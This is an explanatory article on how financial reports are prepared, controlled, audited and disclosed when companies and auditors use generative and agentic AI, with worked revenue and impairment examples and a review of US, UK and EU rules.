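# Audit standards and disclosure rules for AI-generated analysis in financial reporting

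## How financial reports are made and checked, and where AI enters

In a financial report, a company tells its investors how much it earned over a period and what it owned and owed at the end. The main part is the financial statements: an income statement, a balance sheet, a cash flow statement and the notes that explain them. Management adds a written commentary. The company's staff prepare the report, its directors approve it, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the statements and publishes an opinion on them.

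Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare some of the figures and text in their financial reports, and auditors use it to help test them. Generative AI produces content in response to an instruction, called a prompt, such as an accountant's request for a paragraph on sales. In this field it nearly always means a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text using patterns learned from huge amounts of text. Agentic AI carries out several steps towards a goal, with some freedom to choose them. For example, an agentic system might fetch contracts, extract their terms, calculate the revenue and draft the bookkeeping entry, usually using an LLM to propose each next step. These definitions follow *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, wrote for audit firms.

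### One revenue figure, from contract to publication

A hypothetical British manufacturer has annual revenue of £400 million and profit before tax of £40 million. On 1 October it signs a £1.2 million contract to supply a machine and two years of maintenance. It delivers the machine that day, and the customer pays in full. The sales staff are responsible for the terms they agreed, and the finance department decides how much of the money counts as this year's revenue. It can't count the full £1.2 million, because some of the maintenance will be provided after the year ends.

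Under the international revenue standard, IFRS 15, and its nearly identical US counterpart, ASC 606, accountants identify the contract, list the separate promises in it, determine the price, divide the price among the promises, and record revenue as the company fulfils each one. Suppose the machine would sell separately for £1 million and the maintenance for £250,000. The accountants split the £1.2 million in that proportion, which gives £960,000 for the machine and £240,000 for the maintenance. By the 31 December year-end, the company has delivered the machine and three of the 24 months of maintenance, so it records revenue of £960,000 plus £30,000, or £990,000. The other £210,000 goes on the balance sheet as an obligation to the customer.

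An accountant enters these amounts in the ledger, the company's running record of transactions. Mistakes are easy to make at this step, so companies use internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the statements. For example, the person who enters a contract cannot also approve the entry, and a second accountant compares the ledger with the signed contract. Management is responsible for these controls, and in many countries the law says so explicitly.

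At the year-end the finance team, under the chief financial officer, adds up the ledger and prepares the statements. The £990,000 is included in a single revenue line of £400 million. That line need not be right to the pound, but it should not contain a material misstatement, which is an error or omission large or important enough to affect investors' decisions. Auditors usually express materiality, the threshold above which a misstatement matters, as a sum of money. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, here £2 million. The percentage is only a rule of thumb. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in 1999 that a much smaller misstatement can be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit.

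Management then writes the commentary, which Americans call management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) and British companies put in a strategic report. It explains the results, for example by stating that revenue rose 6% "on strong demand". The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) points out that the commentary is often the only section to discuss strategy, performance and uncertainty together in plain language.

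The draft report goes to the audit committee, a group of directors who question the finance team and oversee the outside auditor, and then to the full board. The board is responsible for the whole report, including the commentary. In the United States, the chief executive and the chief financial officer also sign personal statements vouching for it.

By then the audit has been running for months. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the partner who leads the audit answers for the opinion, which states whether the statements are fair in all material respects. To give it, the auditor needs reasonable assurance: high but not absolute confidence that the statements contain no material misstatement. Auditors often reason about this with a simple product:

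audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves statements that are materially wrong. It depends on the risk of material misstatement, which is the chance that such an error got into the statements and past the company's controls, and on detection risk, which is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts the risk of material misstatement in revenue at 50%, the tests must have no more than a 10% chance of missing such an error, since 10% of 50% is 5%. Few auditors use exact numbers, but they use the same reasoning to decide how much to test, so they test more when a company's controls are weak.

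The tests produce audit evidence, the information an auditor relies on to support the opinion. For the machine contract, this might be the signed contract, a delivery note with the customer's signature and the payment on the bank statement. The auditor considers whether there is enough evidence, whether it is relevant and how reliable it is. A confirmation directly from the customer is generally more reliable than a document from the company's own files. The auditor records the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached in the audit file. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to follow the work by reading the file.

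The audit opinion covers the financial statements and their notes but not management's commentary, which is the part of the report that generative AI writes most fluently. The auditor reads the commentary for material inconsistencies with the statements or, under the international standards, with what the team learned during the audit. If the commentary gives revenue growth as 6% and the income statement shows 4%, the auditor must raise the discrepancy, but the auditor need not gather evidence on whether "strong demand" caused the growth. UK and EU law go a little further and require the auditor to state whether management's report meets the legal requirements and whether the audit found material misstatements in it. Even then, the auditor does not test the text the way they test the revenue figure.

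Finally, the company publishes the report and files it with the authorities, and is accountable to investors and regulators for its contents. Many US companies announce their results in a press release before they file the audited report, and the auditor ordinarily has no duty even to read that release.

### Who writes the rules

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that most of the world uses, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American ones. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international auditing standards, which countries adopt or adapt. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets them for most other audits.

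| Companies | Accounting rules | Auditing standards | Disclosure rules and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, listed | FASB | PCAOB | SEC, which also oversees the PCAOB; the PCAOB inspects audit firms |
| US, private | Usually FASB | AICPA | State licensing boards; peer review among firms |
| UK, listed groups | IASB, after UK endorsement | FRC, adapting the IAASB's | Financial Conduct Authority (disclosure); FRC (review of accounts, audit inspection) |
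| EU, listed groups | IASB, after EU endorsement | National standards, mostly built on the IAASB's | National authorities; the European Securities and Markets Authority coordinates enforcement of reporting rules |

When the US Senate debated compulsory audits in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked the accountants' only witness, Colonel Arthur Carter, who would audit the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress did not create an outside overseer, the PCAOB, until 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. George Botic, a PCAOB board member, recounted the exchange in a 2026 speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. He said the PCAOB's staff carried out more than 200 inspections of firms in 2025 and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits.

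### Where companies use AI

KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), which has the broadest recent figure for companies, reports that 75% actively use AI in their finance departments, compared with 30% in 2024. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, surveyed 1,013 senior leaders online in March 2026, all at companies with revenue of at least $250 million ($500 million in the United States). Technology and finance companies make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy. KPMG changed its questions between the two surveys, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. KPMG also sells AI services to the people it surveyed.

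About 64% of respondents reported deploying or scaling generative AI, and about 71% had reached that stage or a later one with agentic AI. This is odd because most agentic systems contain an LLM, so agentic use should be lower. Perhaps respondents call older automation "agentic" because the word is fashionable, or perhaps the longer scale that KPMG offered for agentic AI led more of them to choose a higher stage. Either way, the 71% is weak evidence that autonomous systems are doing the bookkeeping at most large companies.

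Companies first used AI for work around the ledger. In 2024 they told the PCAOB that staff used generative AI for first drafts of internal documents, such as summaries of accounting standards, and for repetitive work such as reconciling accounts, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. Its use has since moved towards the judgments in the statements. *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes companies using it in the estimates that outside auditors review. In the machine contract, one such estimate could be the £250,000 stand-alone price of the maintenance, which the company has to estimate if it never sells maintenance separately. Of the 163 American finance leaders in the same KPMG survey, 48% named the accuracy of AI-generated financial outputs as a top concern, while 93% expected to be deploying or scaling AI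 in finance within 18 months, according to KPMG's *Finance leaders race to scale AI* (2026).

Estimates of AI use in the text around the financial statements depend on what is measured. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff, who handle a company's communication with shareholders, already used AI. It also cites text analysis that attributes at most 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024 to generative AI. The two figures are compatible because the survey covers any use of AI, while the analysis of the previous year's text counts only words that still look machine-written in the published document. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US company reports, in which AI-generated sentences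 rose 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study also found that investors seemed to learn less from sections with more AI drafting.

Many companies also employ internal auditors, who check the company's own procedures and have no part in the published opinion. Gartner (2026), a research firm, polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar. It reported that 93% of internal audit departments used AI in some way, mostly for planning and drafting, and that only 30% used it for testing. These figures may overstate use, because people who sign up for such webinars are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

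### Where outside auditors use AI

Outside auditors use AI to help assess risk and, in a growing number of cases, to test an entire population of transactions, where they traditionally drew a sample. Botic mentioned both uses in his speech. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) published a report on auditors' use of AI in April 2026. Acts Online's summary, *IFIAR* (2026), lists uses that include spotting unusual transactions and keeping procedures consistent across countries. IFIAR (2026) cautions that the report's observations rest on what members and firms chose to share and are not comprehensive.

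The FRC's guidance describes a hypothetical tool that could be used to review the machine contract. The auditor uploads the company's contracts, and the tool splits them into indexed passages. An LLM then uses a prompt written in advance by specialists to extract passages that may signal trouble. Some signals are easy to identify, such as the word "refund" or an unusually long term. Others require judgment, such as whether the maintenance is really a separate promise from the machine, and the LLM gets a separate prompt for each of these. An ordinary calculation turns the signals into a risk score for each contract, and a human auditor tests every contract above a set score. By default, nobody checks the tool's assessments of the other contracts. The auditor checks only that the overall result fits what the team knows about the company, but must watch for signs of trouble among the untested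 contracts.

The large firms are moving beyond single tools to agentic AI. EY (2026) announced in April a worldwide roll-out of the technology inside its audit platform, which processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of bookkeeping entries a year. The Paypers' *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets* reports that about 130,000 staff work on the platform and that EY expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that PwC and Deloitte are adopting agentic AI for tasks such as analysing financial statements. Participants in the IAASB's roundtables expected a shift towards work that AI agents coordinate under human oversight, according to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026).

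The best available figure for the wider profession comes from a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals, 66% of whom said AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in selected functions, or in pilot projects, according to IT Brief UK's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026). The research company IDC ran the survey, and Caseware, which sells audit software, paid for it. Because the figure includes pilots and strategies, it does not show how many audit opinions depend on AI output. Clients have mixed views of the results. Half of the finance leaders in a survey described by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) thought AI had improved their latest audit, though those audits covered 2024 accounts.

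### Five kinds of faulty output

The FRC sorts the faults in an LLM's output into five kinds. Each could strike the machine contract:

- Hallucination: the model makes information up. Asked for proof of delivery, it cites a certificate dated 12 October that nobody ever issued.
- Omission: the model leaves out something that belongs in the answer. Suppose the contract let the customer reject the machine until tests finished in February. If the summary drops that clause, the company records £960,000 a year too early.
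- Distortion: the model changes the meaning or emphasis of what it read. The contract offers a £60,000 bonus if the machine hits a demanding target, and the summary gives the price as £1.26 million.
- Faulty reasoning: the facts are right and the conclusion does not follow. The model notes that the customer has paid in full and concludes that all £1.2 million is this year's revenue, which overstates it by £210,000.
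- Inconsistency: the model contradicts itself, or departs from its earlier answers for no good reason. It treats maintenance as a separate promise in this contract and as part of the machine in another with identical wording.

None of these errors reaches the £2 million threshold by itself. But a badly written prompt can cause an AI system to miss the same clause in every contract the company has, whereas a clerk usually misses it in only one. Overlooking the clause in the contracts for three machines would put £2.88 million of revenue in the wrong year.

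### Provenance records and audit trails

To find such an error, someone has to work backwards from the published figure. Two kinds of record help. The first, a provenance record, shows where one output came from. For an AI summary of the machine contract, it would list the file the model read, the model and its version, the prompt, the employee who ran it and the person who reviewed the result.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone else follow a figure or statement back to its sources. It would lead from the £400 million revenue line down to the £990,000, then to the ledger entries, the accountant who made them, the manager who approved them and the signed contract.

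A conventional audit trail can look complete even when it omits the AI model entirely. For example, it can show that an accountant entered £960,000 on 4 October and that a manager approved it on 5 October, but not that the accountant copied the number from an AI summary. A provenance record can describe in detail how the summary was produced without showing whether anyone used it. With an agentic system, the trail also has to include the steps between the instruction and the result, since the system chose some of them itself. The FRC's list of safeguards includes a rule that such a system record its goal, current state and key intermediate outputs.

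## Company controls over AI-generated figures and text

A company is as responsible for a figure that an AI tool produced as for one that an accountant worked out by hand. American and British law both require companies to keep proper records, run controls over their reporting and have named people vouch for the result, whatever software the staff used. Neither requires a separate approval step for AI output.

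### Duties in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 puts much of this duty on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Under section 302, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, they certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. The certification covers the whole report, including any commentary that a chatbot drafted.

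The words "as far as they know" may not protect a chief financial officer who never heard about the chatbot, because the officers also certify that they designed controls to bring material information to their attention and evaluated whether those controls work. If misconduct leads to a restatement of the accounts, section 304 makes both officers repay any bonus they received in the 12 months after the faulty report first came out.

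SEC Rule 13a-15, in the eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, distinguishes two sets of controls. Disclosure controls cover everything the company must report, including management's commentary, and management evaluates them every quarter. Internal control over financial reporting covers the financial statements, and management evaluates it once a year against a recognised framework. Management must also consider each quarter whether this internal control has materially changed. For example, if a company starts using an AI agent for its reconciliations in May, management must consider whether that is a material change in that quarter rather than wait for the annual evaluation.

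Section 404 of the Act requires the yearly evaluation, and guidance from the SEC (2007) describes one accepted way to carry it out. Management publishes its conclusion and, under the SEC's Item 308 (reproduced by FindLaw), must disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. Management cannot conclude that the controls are effective if there is even one material weakness. Because the definition covers possible misstatements, a badly controlled AI tool can be a material weakness before it has made any material error.

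The books-and-records rule, section 13(b)(2)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, requires records that reflect the company's transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail", which the Act defines as enough detail to satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. The rule has no materiality threshold, so a false entry can violate it even if the amount is too small to matter to investors. But it doesn't mention prompts or model versions. A company could arguably comply by keeping a signed contract and a correct ledger entry, even if it threw away the AI summary that connected them.

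Section 404(b) also requires larger listed companies to get their outside auditor's opinion on internal control. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit this requirement to companies whose publicly traded shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt. Many of them already are, and together they account for only 6.5% of the market by value. All public companies would still need management's own assessment, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. But an exempt company doesn't need an outside opinion on whether its controls over an AI tool work.

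### Duties in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Section 386 of the Companies Act 2006 requires British companies to keep records that show and explain their transactions. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the FRC writes for companies with a main London listing, the board also declares in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describes any that were not. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will first report on its controls as of 31 December 2026, in an annual report published in 2027, so there is almost no evidence yet of how boards treat AI in these declarations.

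Provision 29 is broader than section 404 because it covers operational, compliance and reporting controls as well as financial ones. The FRC's guidance includes AI among the technology risks whose controls may be material. Provision 29 is also less strict than section 404, because each board decides which of its controls are material, a company may depart from the provision if it explains why, and no auditor has to attest to the declaration.

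Listed companies in the EU must describe the main features of their internal control over financial reporting, but no EU-wide rule requires them to declare those controls effective. The people responsible for the accounts must state that, to the best of their knowledge, the accounts give a true and fair view.

### What accounting standards require of an estimate

Accounting standards mostly govern the figure and what the company discloses about it, and leave the choice of tool to the company. Under paragraph 32A of IAS 8, the international standard on estimates and errors, a company develops an estimate from "measurement techniques and inputs". The standard doesn't restrict who or what applies the technique, and US accounting rules (GAAP) don't either.

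Some paragraphs in the accounting standards come close to rules on method. IAS 36 covers impairment, the loss a company records when an asset is worth less than its balance sheet amount. Paragraph 33 requires cash flow forecasts to rest on reasonable and supportable assumptions that represent management's best estimate, so management can't pass on a model's forecast without forming a view of it. Paragraph 34 requires management to examine why past forecasts differed from actual cash flows. The American rule for long-lived assets, ASC 360-10-35-30, requires assumptions that are reasonable in relation to those the company uses elsewhere, such as in its budgets. Management would need to explain an AI forecast of 8% growth if the sales budget assumed 3%.

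Under IAS 1, companies must describe the judgments that most affect the accounts (paragraph 122) and the assumptions most likely to cause a material adjustment within a year (paragraph 125). These requirements move to IAS 8 for years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, when IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1. The nearest American equivalent is ASC 275-10-50-8. None of these paragraphs requires a company to say whether an assumption came from a person or an AI model. Paragraph 134(d) of IAS 36 requires companies to describe management's approach to setting the key assumptions behind a goodwill impairment test, and a company that uses a model to set its growth rate should arguably say so there.

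How a tool produced an estimate matters more once the estimate turns out to be wrong. If a forecast fails because the economy changed, the company adjusts its current and future figures. If the forecast left out reliable information that was available at the time, that is an error, and the company must correct the earlier accounts if the error is material. A forecast based on a contract that the model invented would also be an error. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to know what information the tool used.

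### COSO's controls for generative AI

Most American companies assess their internal control against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and finance associations. COSO published guidance on applying that framework to generative AI on 23 February 2026, as Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* notes. The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, but the SEC has not made it compulsory.

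A company following the guidance first lists every use of generative AI, with its purpose, data sources, model and a named owner. It runs periodic scans or surveys to find unapproved uses. It also decides whether generative AI is the right tool, since ordinary software is often more reliable for a task with fixed rules.

COSO puts an AI tool's prompts, confidence thresholds and document sources under the same change control as other important software settings. Someone approves each change, and the company keeps old versions so that staff can restore one if the new version fails. The person who can change the settings should not also review the output. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent matches transactions, posts them to the ledger only when its confidence score exceeds a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and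 then a check on a sample of new postings.

That threshold is useful only if higher-scoring matches are more often correct. COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, so the company has to test whether they are. The guidance does not specify an acceptable error rate.

COSO lists five ways to check outputs: human review, tests on cases with known answers, comparison with other models, continuous monitoring for unusual results, and outside validation. Comparing models takes little effort, but two models may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar text or given the same outdated file. For forecasts, COSO also recommends citations for all material outputs, qualified reviewers, a record of reviewers' disagreements, and a later comparison of the forecasts with actual results.

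The evidence a company should keep depends on whether it relies on the AI. COSO defines reliance as management depending on AI output as part of the evidence that a control works. If AI matches ledger entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. It should then document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee repeats the matching on "all or a sample of items", COSO calls this non-reliance, and the expectations may be lower.

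That second category is too generous because it lets a reviewer check only a sample. Suppose an AI tool matches 1,000 payments to invoices and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who repeats 25 matches chosen at random has about a 28% chance of seeing no errors (0.95 to the power of 25). For the other 975 payments, the company has only the AI's answer and the evidence from the sample, which looks a lot like relying on the tool.

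### What auditors will ask about a company's AI

In October 2026 the AICPA published a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, whose first part covers companies' use of AI. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), auditors should find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI in its reporting. This includes indirect reliance, such as when a sales department's AI demand forecast is used in an asset valuation.

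The aid explains how AI differs from conventional automation and why the difference may change the auditor's view of risk. It also covers the accuracy, completeness, relevance, diversity and volume of the data behind a system (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). The risks it lists include hallucination, bias and outputs that nobody can explain. The AICPA has promised more detail on how to assess the risk of material misstatement when a company uses AI and how to evaluate the resulting evidence.

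Many companies would struggle to answer the auditor's questions. KPMG (2026) found that 42% of organisations were fully "assurance-ready" for finance processes that use AI, and that only 29% tracked where their AI adoption failed. The organisations assessed their own readiness, so the true share may be lower than 42%.

### An impairment forecast and five controls

Suppose the manufacturer also owns a pump division, carried on its balance sheet at £54 million. This includes goodwill, the amount the manufacturer paid for the business above the value of its identifiable net assets. Under IAS 36, the manufacturer must test the goodwill every year. It compares the £54 million with the higher of what it would get by selling the division, after costs, and the division's value in use, which is the present value of the cash it expects the division to generate. Assume a sale would bring in less, so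 the manufacturer compares the £54 million with the value in use.

An AI tool reads the budget, sales reports and market studies, and drafts the forecast. Done correctly, the forecast has cash flow of £5 million next year, growth of 2% a year after that and a pre-tax discount rate of 12%. With constant growth the formula is short:

value in use = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) = £5 million ÷ (0.12 − 0.02) = £50 million

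The company should therefore record a loss of £4 million, which is twice its materiality of £2 million. Any one of the errors below would lead it to record no loss.

| Control | Error it would catch | Value in use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: an accountant compares each input with the approved budget | The tool read last year's budget and took cash flow as £5.5 million | £55 million |
| Model changes: staff rerun old test cases before using a new version | After an update, the tool takes long-term growth as 3% | £55.6 million |
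| Recalculation: an accountant rebuilds the sum in a spreadsheet | The tool treated each year's cash as arriving at the start of the year | £56 million |
| Review: a valuation specialist challenges the assumptions | The tool added £600,000 a year of savings from a reorganisation the company has not committed to | £56 million |
| Sign-off: the chief financial officer compares the ledger and notes with the reviewed file | The reviewed file is right, but an earlier draft showing no loss reached the accounts | £50 million in the file, no loss in the accounts |

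Recalculation is the easiest of these controls to carry out, but it catches only the third error. A spreadsheet that starts from last year's budget also gives £55 million. Recalculation would not expose the error in the reorganisation savings either, because a reviewer must know paragraph 44 of IAS 36 to see that the company may not count them. COSO gives an example similar to the first row, in which a cash flow model used payment terms from an outdated customer contract. The fix was to make forecasts draw payment terms only from a vetted store of current contracts.

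Even a draft that passes all five controls can be wrong, because people may have approved an optimistic budget. Comparing past forecasts with actual results helps here. If the division's cash flow had come in 10% below forecast three years in a row, the reviewer should ask why this year will be different. Another 10% shortfall would mean cash flow of £4.5 million, a value in use of £45 million and a loss of £9 million. Conversely, overestimating next year's cash flow by 8% would hide the whole £4 million loss.

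### Where the controls break

Controls over an AI tool work only if the company knows the tool is being used. COSO uses the term "shadow AI" for systems that staff use outside formal oversight, which anyone with a web browser can do. If an analyst pastes the pump division's sales reports into a personal chatbot account and types the answer into the official spreadsheet, the company's inventory, version control and test cases do not cover that number. CFO Dive quotes Dennis McGowan of the Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents audit firms, as calling it critical for companies to know where and how they use these technologies. Staff surveys will miss some of this use because people may not admit to breaking the rules. Comparing the final inputs with the approved budget works even if nobody admits to using a chatbot, so companies have good reason to put controls on the figure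 as well as the tool.

Change control can also miss changes made by the vendor. A company can approve every edit to its own prompts and still get different answers because the vendor updated the model. In a COSO case about a tool that extracts contract clauses, quarterly monitoring detected that a vendor's update to its text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team returned to the old version within 24 hours. A company can do this only if the vendor still offers the old version. With quarterly checks, the fault could also have gone unnoticed for almost three months, long enough to affect a quarterly report. Running the same test cases before each reporting date would shorten that time.

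Some outputs are hard to review. An accountant can rebuild the pump division's discounting in a few minutes, but may be unable to work out why a model estimated 2% growth from 4,000 customer emails. The Center for Audit Quality described this as a "black box" problem for auditors, and company reviewers have it too. Asking the model to explain its estimate doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation may also be wrong. The reviewer can make a separate estimate from other evidence, such as signed orders, and investigate if the two differ by much. But this takes time that the company hoped to save by using the model, and people tend to check a machine's answers too little in any case.

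Management's commentary gets the least protection. American disclosure controls cover it, but the auditor's opinion on internal control does not. Suppose the manufacturer's revenue rose 6% because prices went up 7% while the volume sold fell 1%. A model given only the revenue line could easily write that sales grew "on strong demand". The numbers would agree with the ledger, but the explanation would be false. To catch the error, someone has to ask for evidence of the cause as well as the amount. In another COSO example, an AI assistant drafting a shareholder letter included unpublished internal forecasts. The numbers could have been accurate, in which case checking them against company records would not have revealed the problem.

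### Reporting errors traced to AI

Well-documented cases of AI causing a misstatement in published accounts seem scarce. COSO's cases are illustrations that don't name companies. The broadest figure comes from Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), in which 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached board members or people outside the company. Workiva, which sells reporting software, polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives.

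The 26% is hard to interpret because the survey combines errors in published reports, which mislead investors, with errors in drafts that reached the board but may still be corrected before publication. It also doesn't give the size of the errors or how many were in financial statements. In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, though only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI.

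In November 2021 the American property company Zillow announced that it would stop buying and reselling homes, after an older kind of forecasting model had led it to pay too much for them. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in its quarterly results. The accounts reported the loss, so this isn't an example of a misstatement, but it shows how large an error can become when a company applies one model to thousands of decisions.

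Few cases have been named, but that is only weak evidence that the controls work. A company that corrects its accounts has to explain what was wrong with the numbers, but no rule specifically requires it to say whether they came from a chatbot. If the chatbot was unapproved, the company may not know it was used.

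## What companies must disclose about their use of AI

A report could disclose three things about AI, which people often confuse: how AI affects the company's business, whether the company used AI to prepare its financial reports, and whether its auditor used AI. For example, a manufacturer with a pump division could disclose that customers are buying fewer spare parts because they now use software that predicts pump failures. It could also disclose that an AI tool drafted the cash flow forecast behind its goodwill figure, and its auditor could disclose that an AI tool chose which contracts to test. Current law deals mostly with AI's effect on the business, and an investor can read a company's whole annual report without learning whether AI helped to produce it.

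| What investors might learn | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matters to the business | Required if material | Required if AI is a principal risk or a fair review of the business needs it | Much the same as in the UK |
| AI helped write or calculate the report | No specific duty | No specific duty | No duty in reporting law; the AI Act's labelling duty has an exception that covers most reports |
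| The auditor used AI | No duty to tell investors | No duty to tell investors | No duty to tell investors |

Auditors publish some information about their methods. An American audit report describes any critical audit matters, which are the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgment, and how the auditor addressed them. British and EU audit reports describe the most significant risks and the auditor's response. An auditor may mention an AI tool in these descriptions but doesn't have to. American auditors also file a form that names the lead partner and the other accounting firms that took part, but the form has no place to list software. Article 11 of the EU's Audit Regulation requires the auditor to explain its methodology in a report to the audit committee, but investors don't see that report. In *CII Comments on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (Lynn, 2026), the Council of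 Institutional Investors, an American investor group, asks the PCAOB to keep considering whether auditors' and companies' growing use of technology calls for guidance or new standards.

### Duties that reach AI without naming it

Regulation S-K is the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside the financial statements. Items 105 and 303 apply to AI, although neither mentions it. Item 105 covers material risks. Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, including known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on results.

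American courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its size. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that failure-predicting software halves the pump division's cash flow. Halving it would take about £25 million off the division's £50 million value, so the expected loss is £5 million, compared with the group's annual pre-tax profit of £40 million. If the manufacturer were an American listed company, it would probably have to disclose the risk.

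The part of Item 303 on critical accounting estimates comes closest to requiring companies to disclose AI use in the report itself. A company must explain why such an estimate is uncertain and, where the information is material and reasonably available, how sensitive the figure is to the methods and assumptions behind it. In the pump division's forecast, one extra percentage point of long-term growth was enough to hide the whole loss, so the company should discuss the growth rate. Investors would then know that the estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, but they would not know that a language model suggested that rate.

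Liability for misleading statements fills only part of this gap. SEC Rule 10b-5 prohibits both false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. A company is therefore fairly safe from investors' claims under that part of the rule if it says nothing about how it prepares forecasts. It risks such a claim if it writes "our valuation specialists prepare every forecast" when a chatbot prepares them and investors would consider the difference important.

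The British and European duties are similar. Section 414C of the Companies Act 2006 requires a fair review of the business and a description of its principal risks, and Article 19 of the EU's Accounting Directive requires nearly the same. Listed companies in both places must also publish price-sensitive information promptly, so a company that loses its largest customer to an AI competitor can't normally wait for the annual report to disclose it. British investors can sue a company over a misleading report only if a director knew the statement was wrong or was reckless about it. The company might not be liable for an invented figure that no director noticed, but publishing a chatbot's figures without checking them could well count as reckless.

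On 3 December 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on AI in financial reporting. Targeted News Service gives its title as *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, Hohl wrote that management cannot pass its responsibility to a technology vendor and should have people check more of a system's output until the system has proved reliable. A company may later stop checking every output in real time, but it must keep overseeing the system. This guidance concerns companies' controls. A statement by SEC staff cannot add a disclosure item to Regulation S-K, so companies still have no specific duty to tell investors about the AI tools they use.

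### The advisory committee's proposal

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views to the agency, tried to change this on 4 December 2025. It voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Under the recommendation, companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how the board oversees its use, if it does, and report separately on AI's material effects on internal operations and on consumers.

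Most of this concerns AI's importance to the business, but Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists financial reporting among the internal effects, alongside the workforce, governance and cybersecurity. A company whose goodwill figure depended on an AI forecast might therefore have had to disclose that dependence if it was material. The committee's draft called Regulation S-K's existing items on the business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion "flexible enough" to cover AI (quoted in Ervine, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, 2025), and the committee did not ask for a separate set of rules.

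The committee argued that current disclosures are too inconsistent to compare. It cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies saw AI as a material risk, 40% made AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed board oversight of AI. If the first two figures used the same definition of disclosure, at least a third of the companies that saw AI as a material risk would be failing to disclose it, which Item 105 already forbids. The two counts more likely defined "AI-related disclosures" differently, which would support the committee's complaint about definitions.

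A definition of AI matters because a company might call its ten-year-old forecasting software "AI" when promoting itself to investors but "statistics" when disclosing its risks. President Trump said in November 2026 that the SEC planned to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*). A new name won't solve the problem, because companies would still have to decide which software it covers.

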